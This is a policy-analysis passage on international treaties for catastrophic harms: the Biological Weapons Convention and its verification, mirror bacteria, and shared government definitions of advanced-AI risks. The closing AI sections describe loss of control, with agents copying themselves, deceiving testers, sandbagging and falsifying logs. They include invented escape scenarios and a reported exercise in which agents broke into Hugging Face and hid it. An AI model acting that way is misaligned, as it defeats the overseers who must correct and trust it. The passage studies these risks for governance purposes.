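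Two features of this text have caused trouble ever since. First, a state accused of cheating may hold a veto in the Security Council, or have an ally that does. Second, Articles III and X can conflict. A country that sells a fermentation tank abroad may be fulfilling its duty to share biotechnology or helping the buyer build a weapon, depending on how the tank is used. The convention has no body to decide which, so each government interprets the two duties for itself.

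### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, with the United States and Britain, but it expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products but also developed weapons. Ken Alibek, once the network's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people at its height and the whole programme about 60,000. They worked on plague, smallpox, anthrax and other agents, and tried to engineer antibiotic-resistant strains. By his account, a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year of an order to mobilise. Some of Alibek's claims remain in dispute, but other defectors and later site visits confirmed the general picture.

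Other governments took about two decades to establish this. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention, but some independent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One was the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged Nixon's government to renounce biological weapons. Meselson could not lead a team to the city until after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team mapped where the victims had been on April 2 and found that most had been in a narrow band downwind of the military site. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, the team estimated that less than a gram of airborne spores could have caused the outbreak.

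By then, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had revealed far more about the programme than the outbreak did. He defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and specialists from both countries visited four sites in January 1991. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed to reciprocal visits with the United States and Britain, but these stopped in the mid-1990s after a dispute about access to Russian military laboratories, which outsiders have never inspected.

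Alibek's account suggests that the Soviet Union may have kept its biological weapons partly out of distrust, so its violation of the treaty doesn't necessarily mean that its leaders never shared the understanding of the harm on which the treaty was based. Alibek and his colleagues assumed that the American renunciation was a trick and that they were in a race. He became convinced that the American programme had ended only in December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation that toured its former sites. If officials in Moscow also thought the renunciation was a trick, part of what the treaty lacked was a way for a country that complied to prove it. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because the generals also had military uses in mind for their weapons and might have kept them even if they had known that the Americans had none. The two explanations are compatible, though, since a government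 that sees some value in a weapon has the most reason to want proof that its rival has given it up.

South Africa, like the Soviet Union, violated the treaty, running a secret programme in the 1980s. The US State Department has judged in recent years that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both deny. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine and made the first complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

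Even so, biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent analyst Richard Guthrie, calls this an "underlying success" and gives the convention a major part of the credit. It is hard to tell how much the convention contributed, because states that saw little use for the weapons would mostly have gone without them anyway.

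### Why biology is hard to inspect

Inspectors encounter dual-use equipment at every stage of production. A vaccine factory grows microbes in the same kind of steel tank as a weapons plant, and a freeze-dryer can preserve either a medicine or a pathogen. Finding a dangerous organism does not prove that a site makes weapons either, because some, such as the anthrax bacterium, occur naturally in soil and livestock.

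Inspectors of other weapons can often rely on measuring quantities. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium by weight, and chemical inspectors can look for tonnes of a listed substance. A living agent multiplies, so a state does not need a stockpile. If a bacterium divides every 30 minutes and has enough nutrients, one cell becomes about a trillion in 20 hours, which is roughly the number of spores in a gram of purified anthrax. A government could therefore keep a vial in a freezer and an ordinary factory, and make weapons only when it wanted them. The Soviet Union built its Stepnogorsk plant around this idea of mobilisation.

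The evidence is also easy to remove. Staff can sterilise a tank with steam in hours, as drug companies routinely do between batches. Sensitive genetic tests may still detect traces of a pathogen, but these do not show what anyone meant to do with the pathogen.

Thorough sampling would help inspectors, but it can expose commercial secrets. A drug company's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe that it has spent years improving, or the method for growing it. A swab that could identify a hidden pathogen could also carry the company's strain out of the building. Negotiators usually propose "managed access", under which the host may cover equipment, restrict which tests inspectors run, or show them records instead of a room. These limits protect honest companies' secrets, but they can also help a dishonest company hide weapons work.

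Inspectors would also raise false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 5,000 sites worldwide work on weapons, and that a visit raises suspicion at 80 percent of those sites and 2 percent of the others. Inspectors would then suspect four weapons sites and about 100 innocent ones, so about 96 percent of their suspicions would be wrong. Further visits could clear many of the innocent sites, but each would cost money and strain goodwill, and governments would have an excuse to dismiss a true accusation as another mistake.

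Inspection can still expose a biological weapons program. Iraq, which signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, told UN inspectors after the Gulf War that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors could not disprove this by examining the tanks, so they traced Iraq's purchases and found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrient medium used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. The inspectors succeeded by checking whether the whole operation made sense for its declared purpose. But they needed four years, and they had powers of access that no government would grant voluntarily. The Security Council had imposed those powers on Iraq after its defeat.

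### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Cold War, the convention's parties tried to negotiate a legally binding protocol that would let them check on each other. Talks began in 1995, and in the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. States would declare their most relevant sites, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would visit some of these sites at random and ask about unclear declarations, and could investigate suspected breaches.

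The United States rejected the text on July 25, 2001, and said that no redrafting could fix it. Its representative, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance or deter a state determined to cheat, and that it would endanger commercial secrets and American work on biological defence. The United States also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons, as several developing countries wanted. Members of the Australia Group, an informal club of countries, coordinate these controls.

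European governments and other supporters replied that nobody expected visits to catch every cheat. Declarations would force a violator either to open the offending site to visitors or to hide it, and an undeclared plant, if discovered, would be hard to explain as a vaccine factory. Under managed access the host would decide what visitors saw, which addressed much of the concern about secrets. Critics added that American negotiators had themselves insisted on some of the limits that made the visits weak.

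That September *The New York Times* revealed several secret American defence projects. In one, a team had bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a small plant in Nevada that could produce germs, partly to learn whether intelligence agencies would notice. The project supported the American claim that a small plant is easy to hide, but also the critics' suspicion that the United States had activities it did not want visitors to see.

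The American government was probably right that the protocol would have missed a careful violator, but it was less convincing on the more important question of whether weak checks were better than none. In December 2001 it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the parties did not seriously return to verification for two decades. That left them with voluntary annual declarations, which many do not submit.

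### The Working Group on strengthening the Convention

In 2022 the convention's Ninth Review Conference set up a working group to try again. Its mandate covers seven areas:

1. international cooperation and assistance under Article X;
2. scientific and technological developments;
3. confidence-building and transparency;
4. compliance and verification;
5. national implementation;
6. assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII;
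7. organisational, institutional and financial arrangements.

The conference had encouraged the group to finish by the end of 2025, but the group failed to adopt a report that December (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025) and made only modest progress in February 2026. The group decides by consensus. Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events.

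The ninth session met in Geneva from August 17 to 21, 2026, under the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer. At the start, delegates refused to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. Meyer adjourned early on the first day and told them to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious. "No more my capital wants, my delegation wants", he pleaded at a later meeting, according to the United Nations transcript. By the end, delegations had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, formally or informally. That figure somewhat overstates the progress, because it counts words regardless of how hard they are to agree on, and no part of the text takes effect unless the parties accept all of it.

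Delegates made the most progress on a science and technology mechanism, a standing arrangement for experts to advise the parties on new developments. They agreed that a review group would report to the parties every year and give each review conference a five-year compilation. They also agreed how to fill places on its reporting committee, and that working groups could study particular subjects for a fixed time. Meyer had opened the session by pointing to reports of AI-designed viruses, which made the need for such advice clear. The mechanism would help governments maintain a shared understanding of the danger as biology changes, but it would have no power to check what any of them was doing.

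On verification itself, delegates were only drafting a list of topics for a future working group to discuss, and they agreed on almost all of it by borrowing language from Article I. They still disagreed about whether any eventual arrangements could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about the phrase "legally binding", as it had about the whole protocol in 2001.

Transfer controls remained one of the hardest subjects. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a division between states that want easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes and states that want to keep their sovereign right to refuse exports that might contribute to weapons. Some importing countries want a way to challenge a refusal. India and Norway, which led the small-group talks, found what one of them called "a very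 slim and a very narrow landing zone". On the last day, delegates accepted a paragraph on restrictions that recalled what earlier review conferences had said, along with one of its two sub-paragraphs, but they could not agree on the other.

Delegations also disagreed about how to finance a proposed trust fund to help poorer countries use biology peacefully and safely. India recalled that the fund was originally meant to be financed from compulsory dues, and that delegations had moved to voluntary contributions to seek consensus. The United States then objected to accepting money from donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the European Union, although every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider range of donors. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not.

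Hardly any of these disputes are about the harm itself. No delegation argued that biological weapons were acceptable. The disagreement over verification is about how to prevent the harm, while the quarrels over the fund and export refusals are mainly about who benefits from biology and who pays. The dispute over transfer controls is partly about both, since exporters defend their right to refuse as a way to prevent weapons and importers experience it as a barrier to medicine and industry. Governments also disagree about whose laboratories are a threat. Russia, for instance, wants parties to report on military laboratories that they run abroad, a proposal clearly aimed at the United States.

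UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the final session for December 7 to 11, 2026, so the outcome was still open at the start of that month. The group's report would go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

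Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether another forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could provide a basis for investigating alleged attacks. It has no counterpart to Article X, so diplomats would no longer have to balance controls against cooperation. But many importing countries would then lose the part of the bargain they care about most, and much of their reason to take part.

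## Mirror bacteria: a harm described before it exists

When governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, some of them had weapons programmes to give up or hide. Nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium, and no government has said it wants one. If a shared understanding and a clear account of a harm can produce an early agreement, mirror bacteria are one of the most favourable cases.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life almost always uses only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. It would work like an ordinary bacterium by itself, but it would interact badly with other organisms, because molecules in living things often recognise each other by shape. Immune systems might fail to detect it, and so might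 the viruses and single-celled predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory.

### The warning of December 2024

Scientists raised the danger in the journal *Science* as early as 1992, but funders mostly treated mirror life as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave several million dollars to a team that hoped to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work.

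In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates, scientists working in China, India and Brazil, and the genome researchers Craig Venter and George Church. Thomas Inglesby, who later commented on the AI-designed viruses, also signed. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had once hoped to help create mirror life themselves. Their change of mind makes the warning more credible, because they had a professional interest in finding the risk small.

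The signatories based their warning on a technical report of about 300 pages. Ordinary bacteria regularly get past the skin and the linings of the gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. If it failed to clear a mirror bacterium, the infection could be fatal. Many animals and plants would share this weakness, so the bacterium might infect an unusually wide range of species. With few predators, it might also persist in the environment and keep causing infections. Medicines could protect some people but not whole ecosystems. Designers could try to make the organism dependent on laboratory conditions, but an accident, evolution or another team's design could defeat that safeguard.

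The report presents all this as possible rather than established. Asimov Press observed that "may" and "possible" appear in it hundreds of times. Most signatories had been sceptical of any major risk when they began, but they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

They thought the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. Organisers of a 2026 conference in Singapore suggested in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* that it might come sooner than people had first believed. They pointed to progress on synthetic cells with ordinary chemistry, and said AI might speed up the work.

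### How clear the account is

A drafter can give good answers to two of the five required questions about mirror bacteria. The object is a self-replicating organism made entirely from mirror-image molecules, and it would cause harm through infection and uncontrolled spread. But the word "entirely" could create a loophole. Somebody could build an organism with a few ordinary components and claim that the ban did not cover it, much as France's reading of "specifically designed" would have exempted lasers with a second function.

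An observer might struggle to tell a laboratory working towards a mirror cell from one developing medicines. Adamala and colleagues proposed considering a system to monitor purchases of some mirror-image building blocks, which could help if suppliers in enough countries took part. According to *Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, public health laboratories might not detect a mirror organism with their existing tools after a release.

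A funder can take responsibility for the work it pays for, but governments have not agreed on who would be responsible for a private laboratory, or for a company that moved its research to a country with looser rules.

Mirror bacteria are in one respect easier to regulate than CFCs were, because no industry depends on them. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) identifies few foreseeable benefits beyond scientific curiosity. The main practical one would be using the bacteria to make mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways. Individual mirror molecules, however, do have uses. They can last longer in the body because enzymes have trouble breaking them down, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. A badly drafted ban could therefore harm the makers of these medicines.

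In the terms of the race models, the first state to create mirror bacteria would win almost nothing. A state that believed the warning would hold back even if it expected a rival to go ahead, since a second mirror bacterium would not protect it from the first. According to a 2026 RAND report summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, those who might try anyway are people who reject the scientific concerns, think they can control the risks, or expect to get a weapon they could control.

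If the warning is right, all three would be misjudging the danger, so a better shared understanding of it would give them less reason to proceed. Shared understanding would help less in a race for advanced AI, where a government may accept that the danger is real and still want to win. A better understanding of mirror bacteria would not stop an extremist group that wanted to cause as much harm as possible, a possibility that the two signatories in Think Global Health take seriously.

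### Where to draw the line

Nearly everyone in the debate would allow individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. The hardest disputes concern components that could be used either in medicine or to build a mirror organism, especially a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build proteins in cells. A mirror version could make useful mirror proteins easier to produce, but it might also bring researchers closer to creating a mirror cell.

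Some scientists consider the mirror ribosome a red line, according to WHO. The biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that it might be one at a September 2025 workshop, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Joel Schneider, another participant, noted that there could still be significant technical hurdles between a mirror ribosome and a living organism. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, according to Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026). But he could accept them for manufacturing outside cells, provided that nobody then put one into a cell.

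Adamala and colleagues proposed prohibiting research that aims to create mirror bacteria, as well as the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. The first rule is easy to endorse because hardly anyone now says they have that aim, but a laboratory could evade it by describing the same work as drug development. The second would be easier to check, but it would also restrict some people who have no interest in making an organism.

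Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, favour "evidence gates", scientific milestones fixed in advance at which researchers would have to wait for a review. This would let regulators use evidence that emerges later. The RAND report questions adaptive rules because there are few reliable warning signs, and it could already be too late for containment once the first experiment succeeds. The two approaches are compatible if the gates come well before anyone could make a mirror organism, but gates also depend on laboratories admitting that they have reached one.

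The dispute over mirror ribosomes resembles the UN dispute over human cloning, except that opponents of research cloning thought it wrong in itself. Opponents of mirror ribosomes mostly fear what the ribosomes could lead to, so better evidence or stricter controls might change their minds. Governments could therefore ban the organism first and extend the ban to its components later, much as the ozone treaties grew stricter over time. But a ban on the organism alone would leave little time to stop someone who broke it.

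### How the understanding spread

The warning gained support quickly. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement after a meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. They opposed creating mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. That June, scientists and ethicists at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris also concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, and stressed that funders could help by refusing to pay for it. Scientists met again in Manchester in September 2025 to discuss limits on research, and in Singapore on September 28 and 29, 2026.

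These meetings are weaker evidence of independent agreement than unconnected meetings would be. Some of the signatories advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit set up to continue the discussion. The fund jointly organised the Paris conference, asked the US National Academies to hold their workshop, and supported the Washington workshop that Gillum and colleagues ran in October 2025. A 2025 review by Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety is stronger evidence, because the committee assessed the analysis from outside. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that the committee supported the key findings.

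Opinion was more divided at the Washington workshop than in the statements from Asilomar and Paris. Gillum and colleagues polled the roughly 125 participants, who included biosafety officers, scientists, policy analysts and congressional staff. Asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 34 percent answered "very" or "extremely" and 36 percent said they didn't know. Only 27 percent wanted to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, while 31 percent opposed a prohibition and 42 percent were unsure. Yet 80 percent thought governments should already be considering regulation. The poll does not contradict the Paris conclusion, because someone can oppose an immediate ban without wanting anyone to build the organism. It does suggest that there is much more agreement that mirror organisms should not be built than on how to prevent it.

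In response, several US funders said that they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they support should avoid enabling it. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. The signatories know of nobody who is still trying to create a mirror bacterium.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further than any other international body by recommending a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to define red lines.

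### Objections and replies

Critics dispute how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be. One of them, Dr. Perrin, told the American Association of Immunologists that the discussion had neglected the immune system's capacity to respond, the complexity of virulence factors, and the many drugs already available (AAI, 2025). Virulence factors, the molecules that bacteria use to infect and harm a host, would also be reversed in a mirror bacterium and might not work on ordinary cells. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who signed the warning, responded that everyone needed to agree on how to proceed because an escape could be devastating. His response supports caution but doesn't answer Perrin's scientific points.

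Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted the processing that normally alerts the immune system and did not reliably trigger antibodies. They argue that a mirror bacterium might not need specialised virulence factors to cause disease if the immune system failed to clear it. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

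The evidence about immunity is weaker, because isolated proteins are a limited guide to how a body would respond to a whole bacterium. Ireland notes that glycans, sugar molecules that help immune systems tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, already vary in handedness between species. Immune systems may therefore be better able to detect mirror molecules than the warning implies. Fady wants laboratories to test this through experiments that would not bring anyone closer to making a mirror organism.

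Survival outside the body is also uncertain. David Bikard, who heads synthetic biology at the Institut Pasteur, said current data indicate that a mirror bacterium could survive in the environment, but the environment might also be toxic to it. A few scientists have suggested building one to find out. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and a signatory, objects that the experiment would turn a hypothetical danger into a real one. The Institut Pasteur suggests that researchers could learn much of the same by studying ordinary bacteria in mirror-image surroundings.

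Others think it is too early to act. At the National Academies workshop, Romy Chakraborty said it was premature to identify ways to reduce the risk, and Nicholas Adams said natural barriers might limit progress towards a mirror organism. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe responds by asking what signs would show that it is no longer too early, and who is responsible for watching for them.

The objections are reasons to think a catastrophe is less likely than the most alarming accounts suggest, but they do not show that the chance is negligible. Mirror bacteria would have so few benefits that even a small chance of such a large harm is a good reason not to make them. This argument is weaker for mirror ribosomes and other components, which have more substantial benefits. Further research on the immune system therefore matters less for deciding whether to ban mirror bacteria than for deciding which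 earlier steps toward them to restrict.

### What governments have promised

Scientists broadly agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, although some doubt the risk or oppose an early ban. States have made no such commitment to one another. The *Science* signatories wrote as individuals, and the UNESCO committee and the UN board can advise governments but cannot bind them. The Straits Times reported that no globally binding prohibition existed as of early October 2026.

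The United States has taken the strongest action of any government. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in any of seven ways. The first is "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent", which, according to a footnote, includes creating mirror organisms. Researchers and institutions that fail to recognise and report forbidden work may lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy was scheduled to take effect in mid-November.

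The policy covers only part of the danger. It does not ban privately funded work, and according to another footnote, stopping all American entities from doing such research would require further legislation. The footnote on mirror organisms also does not settle the dispute over ribosomes and other components. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, no government had yet passed a law against creating mirror life.

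Like Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the funding ban is unilateral and requires nothing of other governments. It shows them that the US government takes the harm seriously, which could help build a shared understanding. But the same policy bars federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", which Huxiu takes to include China. The RAND report recommends shared risk assessments and open scientific work with China in particular. American scientists could still discuss the risk with Chinese colleagues, but could not use federal grants for joint experiments in Chinese laboratories to settle the immune question.

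One proposal is to ban mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention already forbids making mirror bacteria as weapons. But its ban depends on purpose, so it probably would not cover a scientist who made them out of curiosity or a company that wanted to use them to manufacture medicines. To cover those cases, governments would have to agree that no peaceful purpose can justify making mirror bacteria, and they would still lack a way to check that nobody was making them.

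## Which harms from advanced AI governments describe alike

A ban on mirror bacteria would cover one kind of organism that hardly anyone wants. Advanced AI, by contrast, is in daily use, and governments worry about dozens of harms it might cause, from lost jobs to human extinction. To negotiate, they would have to choose a few of these harms and define them the same way.

### Four risks that recur in national policies

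The Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a 90-page report by a think tank in Mumbai, argues that for the worst harms they largely do. Its researchers compared the policies of at least eight governments, among them Brazil, India, South Africa and the Emirates as well as the United States, China and the EU, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), an announcement by a foundation that co-hosted the report's launch. They found the same four extreme risks gaining attention, which ICT4Peace describes in more detail:

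1. *Cyber escalation.* AI systems could find software flaws and carry out multi-stage attacks by themselves. The worst case is a miscalculation in nuclear early warning or command, because AI may leave people less time to decide.
2. *Biological and chemical uplift.* Uplift is the improvement in a person's chances of completing a harmful task. Here the fear is that AI helps people without expert training to make dangerous agents.
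3. *Mass manipulation.* Someone could run influence campaigns larger and more sophisticated than earlier propaganda.
4. *Loss of control.* AI systems could act beyond reliable human control, for instance by copying themselves, acquiring resources, deceiving safety testers or improving themselves without supervision.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) calls these the four risks "nobody disputes". But even the report's promoters differ on the list. The GCSP article proposes an international compact limited to all four, while the ICT4Peace announcement describes one aimed at two "ultimate dangers": weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control.

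### What the national texts cover

The European Union comes closest to the list. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the code's four specified risks as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Act exempts military and national security uses.

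In China the main text is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. It is guidance rather than law. The first edition already warned of AI trying to seize control from humans, as China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) reported, although China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* describes loss of control as an addition in the second edition, of September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in the second edition about both loss of control and the abuse of openly released models. The second edition also warns that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

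The American federal position has changed more. President Biden's 2023 executive order singled out models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His own order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. According to GCSP, the scheme focuses on cybersecurity and rules out mandatory licensing.

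California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, is more precise than any of these. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident, of a kind listed in the law, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

| Harm | EU code | China's 2025 framework | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Named | Named | Covered if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight |
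| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | Covered if the AI gives expert-level help |
| Mass manipulation | Named | Named, as a threat to social and political order | Absent |
| Loss of control | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | AI seizes control from humans | AI evades its developer's or user's control |

Mass manipulation is the weakest candidate for a shared description. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in September 2026 on six principal AI risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. The Trump administration's AI plan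 of July 2025, by contrast, told federal standards officials to delete references to misinformation from their guidance on AI risk. A rule that Beijing saw as protection against manipulation would look like censorship in Washington, which would put the governments in much the same position as the negotiators on terrorism.

Governments share a fear of AI-driven cyberattacks on their own hospitals and power grids, but several also want to be able to carry out such attacks on other countries. Their positions therefore match best on AI that helps terrorists make or use biological and chemical weapons, since no government gains from that. Even there, the texts mostly contain instructions for companies, not commitments to other governments.

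The similar wording is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the drafters read the same experts. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a May 2026 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, cites the *International AI Safety Report*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has suggested, in an article for the university's security studies centre (CISS), that American and Chinese officials adopt that report's three categories: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. Expert communities are supposed to bring governments together through shared sources, but eight governments that borrow from one report have not reached the same conclusion independently.

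### Summit declarations from Bletchley to Delhi

The agreement on the four risks is older than the Strategic Foresight Group implies. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 as explicitly focused on advanced capabilities and extreme risks. In the summit's declaration, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of concern, along with "unintended issues of control".

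Ministers were more specific in Seoul in May 2024. They described the risks of AI helping non-state actors to acquire chemical or biological weapons, and of AI evading human oversight through deception or by replicating itself without permission. With the next summit in mind, they also agreed to work on thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the statement, but China, which took part in the meeting, did not.

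Governments never set the thresholds. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that dealt largely with access, jobs, energy use and trust. About 60 countries signed, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. In Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a declaration about sharing AI's benefits. It discussed safety in terms of secure and trusted systems and did not specify any catastrophic harm.

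Over the four summits, the governments that mattered most signed together only when the text was either new and general, as at Bletchley, or contained little about catastrophe. China did not sign the Seoul declaration, the only one that began to describe loss of control as a set of observable acts. Four documents are limited evidence, however, since each host chose its own theme and China's absence from the Seoul list may have had little to do with the wording.

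### What counts as losing control

Loss of control is hard for a treaty drafter to pin down on every point that the hijacking convention settles. Definitions differ first on how severe it must be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as a situation in which "AI disempowers humanity in pursuit of goals not aligned with our collective interests", probably ending in extinction. The *International AI Safety Report* sets a lower threshold, which is met when systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The EU code requires only that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down one model.

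Three invented cases show how much room this leaves.

- An AI agent with orders to tidy a database also deletes records it was told to keep, and staff restore them from a backup.
- An agent copies itself to a rented server and runs there for a week before its developer finds it.
- Copies spread to machines in several countries, and nobody can locate them all.

Most engineers would call the first case a bug. The second might meet the EU code's definition of loss of control, the third would probably meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s, and none meets MIRI's. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) proposes grading such events as "deviation", "bounded" loss of control or "strict" loss of control, according to how severe and lasting they are.

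Severity and duration can vary independently, which makes it hard to choose a single scale. Suppose an agent evades its operators, shuts down equipment in a hospital, and seriously injures 60 patients before someone switches it off an hour later. That incident meets California's test but fails the Strategic Foresight Group's, because the loss of control was reversible. A stray copy that does no damage but that nobody can ever delete would fail California's test and meet the Strategic Foresight Group's. Irreversibility is also a poor trigger for a treaty obligation, because nobody can establish that control is permanently lost until every attempt to recover it has failed, and by then a duty to prevent the loss is useless.

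Outside observers would have little evidence. Some signs are fairly plain, such as a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), ignoring a command to stop, or falsifying its activity logs. But only the developer normally sees them, and a system capable of deceiving its testers might show none. ICT4Peace notes that models have already shown "sandbagging" in tests, deliberately performing below their ability.

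Responsibility is just as hard to assign. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A victim country would see only the intrusion into its network, so it could mistake an accident for an attack. A government whose hackers were caught could also falsely claim that an AI had escaped control.

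### Whether it is too speculative to negotiate over

People who want to leave loss of control off the agenda have a reasonable case. Experts disagree about how fast and how far AI will advance, as Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out. Lewis, writing for CEPA, complains that blanket bans appeal to commentators and Congress because they avoid the hard work of identifying specific risks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two countries to keep to shared technical problems such as cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and "reliability failures". The term "reliability failures" covers the milder forms of loss of control, and people can use it without accepting a theory about extinction. According to Thorbecke, officials in Beijing dismissed the American alarm of September 2026 as "fearmongering".

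The opposing view is that events in 2026 have made this argument out of date. VOA reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one government would likely notify the other if an agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Such a breach is a specific event with an identifiable date and victim, and it is recorded in logs.

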